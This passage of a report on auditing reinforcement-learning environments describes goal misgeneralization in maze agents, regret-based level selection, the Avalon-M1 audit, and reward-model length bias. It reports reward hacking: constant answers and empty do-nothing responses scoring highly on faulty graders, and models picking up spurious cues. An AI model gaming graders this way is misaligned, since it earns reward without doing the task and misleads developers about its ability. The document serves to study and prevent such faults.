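$$v(o)=v(g)\,\frac{M(o,g)}{M(g,g)}.$$

Here *M*(*o*, *g*) is the similarity of the two objects, calculated by adding up the similarities between each feature of one and each feature of the other. Brown and Young estimated these feature similarities from the agents' behaviour. The table below uses their estimates and sets the value of the training object to 1.

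| Training object | Value of a blue object of the same shape | Value of a red plus |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 0.73 |

The model therefore predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will choose a blue cross over a red plus, and that an agent trained on a red diamond will choose the red plus over a blue diamond.

Across all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs, those with a difference of at least 10 percentage points between the two objects. When Brown and Young left out the outcome in which the agent reached neither object, the accuracy was 79.03%. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the model.

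The only result reported for agents held out of the fitting is the average error in the predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence (0 would be a perfect match). This error was 0.153, almost the same as the 0.151 for the fitted data and much lower than the 0.368 for a model that gives every outcome equal probability, so the model does not seem to have simply memorised the agents it was fitted to. A version that used only the last stage of training had a held-out error of 0.207. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.155, which suggests that, on average, which objects an agent had trained on mattered much more than their order.

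A separate figure of 89.73% measures how consistent the agents were. Brown and Young scored the objects using three quarters of an agent's test pairs, then predicted its choices in the remaining quarter. Because these predictions rely on the agent's other test choices, the figure does not show how well anyone can predict a goal from training alone.

An audit could identify which features occur together in training, which is one input to such a model. It could not supply the similarities, which Brown and Young had to estimate by training and testing agents. They used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and ran each training sequence once. An auditor would need to estimate the similarities again for another game, for example by training a set of small agents.

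### Two goals from the same data

Even within one agent, two parts can learn different things from the same training data. In the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, the critic valued the wall at the end of the level, while the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to move right. One might expect the two to agree, because the training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's moves.

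The test with the permeable wall showed that the actor was not seeking the states the critic rated highest. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the character stood just to the left of the wall. The actor kept moving right instead of staying there or coming back.

Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to different biases in the actor and the critic, and note that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one. An auditor therefore cannot predict what an agent will do from its critic's value estimates alone.

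### Choosing levels by regret

Since a low correlation does not guarantee the intended goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing how training selects levels. Ordinary training maximises the average return, so a rare level has little influence. They instead use regret, the difference between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

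The minimax expected regret objective is to find a policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible, so a level counts fully even if the generator almost never produces it.

For this objective, Theorem 2 guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within *ε* of the lowest possible, its return in deployment is within *ε* of the best possible, whatever mixture of the available levels occurs there. The proof relies on the agent being able to see the whole level. A single policy could then in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy within *ε* of that has a regret of at most *ε* in every level, including every distinguishing one.

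The guarantee weakens if the search for high-regret levels is imperfect or if the agent cannot see part of the level. It also covers only levels in the search space.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that approximate this objective. Robust prioritized level replay draws new levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest regret. The agent trains only on these stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

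An agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels build up in the store. In Cheese in the Corner, agents learned the intended goal under every regret-based method tested when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that percentage. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three games, even when only 0.001% of the levels were distinguishing.

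These methods take about twice as long as ordinary training because they play extra levels to estimate regret. They also miss some cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested saved agents on 122 cheese positions in the same maze and found some that the agents still handled badly. Selecting levels by regret can also create new correlations, as in the earlier example of maze size and goal distance.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret does not work because it favours unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. The agents performed badly even in ordinary levels.

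### Where regret-based selection fails

Level replay can only reuse levels that the generator has produced, so it cannot make distinguishing levels more frequent if the generator never produces any. ACCEL has the same problem if its changes to levels cannot create distinguishing ones. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move the walls and the mouse in Cheese in the Corner, but not the cheese.

In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese anywhere, or to switch between many keys and many chests. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even when the original generator produced no such levels. The designer has to decide which changes to allow, and an audit can help by listing the constant and tied features that those changes need to vary.

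Keys and Chests exposed a different weakness, in how regret is estimated. Calculating regret requires the best achievable return in a level, which the program usually has to estimate. The practical estimate in these experiments was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. With 10 keys and only 3 chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, so this estimate tends to be too low.

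Suppose the best possible return in a level is 2.9, the agent now averages 2.0 because it wastes time collecting keys, and it has never scored above 2.1. Its true regret is 0.9, but the program estimates 0.1 and may discard the level. With this kind of estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. It did much better with exact regret values, but the program had to check 21,600 possible sequences of keys and chests per level to compute them. That is feasible in a small grid with 13 objects, but in few larger games.

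## Can the environments that train language models be audited in the same way?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, programs that produce text. Instead of a level, the model gets a written task, such as a question to answer or a program to repair. The reward comes from a grader, which may run tests, compare the answer with a stored one, or use another language model to score the answer.

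Two steps of the audit are harder for environments that train language models. A maze generator draws each level from a limited set of parameters, which an auditor can log. Text tasks often come from code repositories, existing datasets and other language models, so there is no comparable set of parameters to log. A CoinRun agent chooses among a few moves, but a language model can write anything, so the auditor could measure any number of features of its answers.

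The tasks also vary far more than the levels of one game. The model in *Avalon-M1* trained on 30,509 tasks from a pool of about 2.2 million, in 147 environments that included software engineering, trading and cricket betting. A feature such as the number of failing tests applies to a programming task but not to a betting task.

### Grader faults and confounded tasks

Audits of text environments can find two different problems. The first is a form of reward misspecification, in which the grader rewards the wrong thing, such as a program that doesn't work. In the second, the grader scores every answer correctly, but the tasks share an incidental feature that the model can use as a cue. Only the second is a confound in the sense used for CoinRun, where the reward was always correct.

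An auditor can often tell a faulty grader from a feature correlated with reward by reading attempts that earned a reward. If some of those attempts did not complete the task, the grader is at fault. If they all completed it, the auditor can look for features that accompanied success or the right choice of action.

Graders can also reject correct work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites audits of both kinds of error. One found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) could give credit for work that did not solve them. Another, by OpenAI, found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from a programming benchmark rejected correct solutions, though that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark.

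To find a faulty grader, the auditor needs a second way to judge the work, because the audit takes the recorded reward as its reference.

### The Avalon-M1 audit

The developers of Avalon-M1 checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days, looking for malformed results, technical failures, signs that an agent had reached the answer or the grader's files, and clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also took the three best sessions in each environment, reconstructed the submitted work from the edit history and checked what it did, so that they could judge it independently of the recorded reward. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

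They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table shows how many environments needed each of the main kinds of fix, and some needed several.

| Fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| The environment revealed part of the reference answer | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
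| The reward was badly designed, for example by paying passive play as much as active play | 11 |
| A language model used as a grader failed to give a usable verdict | 11 |

The list has no category for tasks that share an incidental feature, so it gives no estimate of how common confounds are.

Technical failures can also create misleading correlations. If an environment returns a score of zero when a session crashes, the training algorithm treats the crash as a real failure. *Avalon-M1* points out that such zeros correlate with behaviour. For example, if long sessions run out of memory more often than short ones, length predicts low reward, and the model may learn to stop early even if the grader judges every finished answer correctly.

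The developers first noticed many of the faults in training logs, not in the code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own models, similarly argues for auditing throughout training because a model may find shortcuts that earlier screening missed. Confirmed reward hacking, meaning reward earned through such shortcuts, stayed below 2% of the logged attempts. The true share may be higher because the audit may have missed some cases. The training system also set the reward for confirmed cases to zero, which would have discouraged reward hacking.

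### Why one exact score is suspicious

Suppose a grader runs 100 test cases, each with the answer "valid" or "invalid", and the correct answer is "invalid" for 80 of them. Genuine attempts will fail different cases, so their scores will vary. A program that always answers "invalid" passes the same 80 cases every time, so all sessions that submit one will score exactly 80.

In one Avalon-M1 environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly the score that a constant answer earned. That score was 75% of the best honest result, even though the constant answer contains no information about which cases are valid.

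One remedy that the developers used is Youden's *J*, a score that corrects for guessing. If $p_v$ is the share of valid cases that a program judges correctly, and $p_i$ is the share of invalid cases, then

$$J=p_v+p_i-1.$$

The table compares three ways of scoring the invented example. The random guesser's figures are averages.

| Strategy | Share of all cases correct | $p_v\times p_i$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
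| Always "invalid" | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Random guess | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correct on 90% of each kind | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A grader that multiplies the two shares gives no reward for a constant answer but still rewards random guessing. One of the environments used such a grader, and in a simulation a random guesser scored about 12,200 on it, roughly eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution.

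A cluster of identical scores can also be harmless. If a grader gives only a pass or a fail, every session gets one of two scores, and many of a good model's sessions will get the higher one. The auditor can find out whether the cluster is harmless by submitting trivial answers and seeing how they score. *Avalon-M1* recommends checking that constant, empty, always-fail and do-nothing strategies all score about zero.

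### Scoring an agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles customer requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and decline. But the grader only checks that the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes.

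Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The do-nothing agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent that attempted every request and failed all the impossible ones would have to solve 61% of the possible ones to match the do-nothing agent.

τ-bench is a test, but a model trained on these tasks with this grader could learn to do nothing whenever a request looked difficult. The fault is in the grader, which cannot distinguish a correct refusal from inaction. Removing the impossible tasks would hide it, but the model would then get no practice at declining. A better fix would require the agent to explain why the request is impossible, and would check the explanation.

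Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes, and seven had flaws in their tasks. The checklist also recommends writing an automatic solver to prove each task can be completed, which would catch graders that reject correct work. These results describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and later versions may differ.

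Doing nothing can score higher than trying, even when inaction scores zero. In trading, for example, an honest attempt can lose money. In several environments where rewards could be negative, Avalon-M1's developers excluded attempts with zero reward from training to discourage inaction.

### A correct grader with confounded tasks

The needless web searches in *Spurious Tool Use* are a clear example of the second problem, because the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The training set had 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions, and in each training run only one type carried a marker. The researchers then tested the model on the same questions with and without the marker.

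The largest effect came from a marker that looked like a web index label and had accompanied the factual questions in training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, adding the marker raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so anyone who checked only the answers could easily have missed the change.

An audit that correlated the marker with reward could have missed it too. Early in training, the model answered about 45% of both types of question correctly, so the marker carried almost no information about reward. By the end, the model's accuracy was about 75% on factual questions and 45–50% on mathematical ones, so the marker carried about 0.06 bits of information about reward. Yet it carried 1 bit about the type of question, which it identified perfectly.

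The researchers also varied how consistently a different marker, an instruction about the answer's format, accompanied factual questions. The figures in the second column below hold if half of all questions carried the marker. The last two columns show how many percentage points the search rate rose on two sets of math questions.

| Marked questions that were factual | Marker and question type share | DeepMath | GSM8K |
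|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 0.531 bits | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 0.278 bits | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.119 bits | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect nearly disappears between 80% and 70%, but this is weak evidence for a general threshold. The experiment used one model with 7 billion parameters, trained it for only 30 steps, and ran each condition once.

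The marker's meaning also mattered. When the factual questions came with markers that resembled computer code, the search rate rose by at most 3.5 points. These markers identified the question type as reliably as the web-index label did, so an audit would have given both the same score. An audit of the new tasks doesn't measure what a language model has already learned from other text about where such markers usually appear.

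Markers on the mathematical questions did not noticeably increase the use of code on factual ones. The model's mathematics barely improved in training, so *Spurious Tool Use* suggests that a model picks up such a cue only for a tool it has learned to use well. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on only one skill that improved and one that did not.

### Answer length and reward

Researchers have measured answer length more than most other surface features. Much of this work concerns reward models. A developer trains a reward model to grade answers, using pairs in which the better answer is labelled, and then trains the language model to earn high grades from it.

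In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this process on three datasets. WebGPT contains answers to general questions, judged by people. Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences. For each question, they took eight answers and calculated the correlation between length and reward.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
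|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Information this gives about the preference | 0.009 bits | 0.027 bits | 0.050 bits |
| Correlation of length with the learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

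The second row follows from the first. Length was a weak confound in the reward model's training data, and once the reward model had learned it, length became a fault in the language model's grader. An audit of the preference data would have found little, especially in WebGPT, where the reward model's scores came to correlate most strongly with length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, with a target to keep answers from growing without limit. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained model 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward. Any preference the judges had for long answers probably does not fully explain this result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the untrained model produced even longer text on WebGPT but won only 48% of comparisons.

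Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers were equally likely to be preferred. The correlation between length and reward fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but only to 0.62 on RLCD, and the reward models became less accurate on all three datasets.

Reward is less closely correlated with length in later reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including some of the best available. Across a varied set of answers, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.611 for the oldest model and 0.267 for one of the newer ones. Among answers to the same question, the average size of the correlation was only 0.10 across all five. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 for 5,000 questions with five answers each, and concludes that length was not the dominant factor. The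 longest answer still scored highest in 30.8% of cases, versus 20% expected by chance.

These correlations are hard to interpret because a longer answer may be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the link between length and reward reflects useful content and cannot be removed. Fein and colleagues therefore changed length while keeping correctness fixed. For each mathematics question, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one, averaging 171 words, and with a wordy correct one, averaging 477. An unbiased reward model should score the wordy answer above the incorrect one as often as it does the concise answer.

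The oldest model favoured the wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them. The newer model with a correlation of 0.267 was among those that had overcorrected, so its positive correlation was misleading. If its developers had responded by penalising length further, they would have made the problem worse.

### Adapting the earlier methods

An auditor of text tasks can reuse trivial baselines, checks for constants, and correlations with surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such features by counting characters, line breaks, bold marks and exclamation marks, and by calculating how much of the answer repeats words from the question. Partial-input baselines can help find cues that nobody thought to list.

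The auditor should calculate these correlations separately for each type of task, because an overall correlation can hide differences between types. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used judges' scores for flattery and excessive agreement in 1,200 answers, rather than a training reward. The correlation between these scores and answer length was 0.178 overall, but 0.548 in one category and −0.163 in another.

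Training logs often contain suitable data. Avalon-M1's training compared the rewards of 16 attempts at each task. An auditor can compare answer lengths within each task in the same way, and can run a permutation test by shuffling rewards only among attempts at the same task. This keeps difficult tasks, which may need longer answers and earn less reward, from distorting the result.

However, comparing attempts at the same question cannot detect a marker in the question, because the marker is the same in every attempt. The model in *Spurious Tool Use* learned its cue even though its training algorithm also made these comparisons. The auditor therefore needs a second table, with one row per task, to compare the question's features with the task type, the correct answer and the required tool.

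Checks for constants should cover the tasks that the model learns from. Avalon-M1 discarded groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. If a grader gives zero to every attempt at an impossible task, this filter removes the task, and the model learns only from solvable tasks.

Environments that train language models have no exhaustive list of parameters, so an auditor cannot report every feature that never varied. But once the auditor suspects a feature, it can be easier to change in text than in a game. The auditor needs only a text editor to add a marker to a mathematical question, but would need access to the generator to move the coin in CoinRun.
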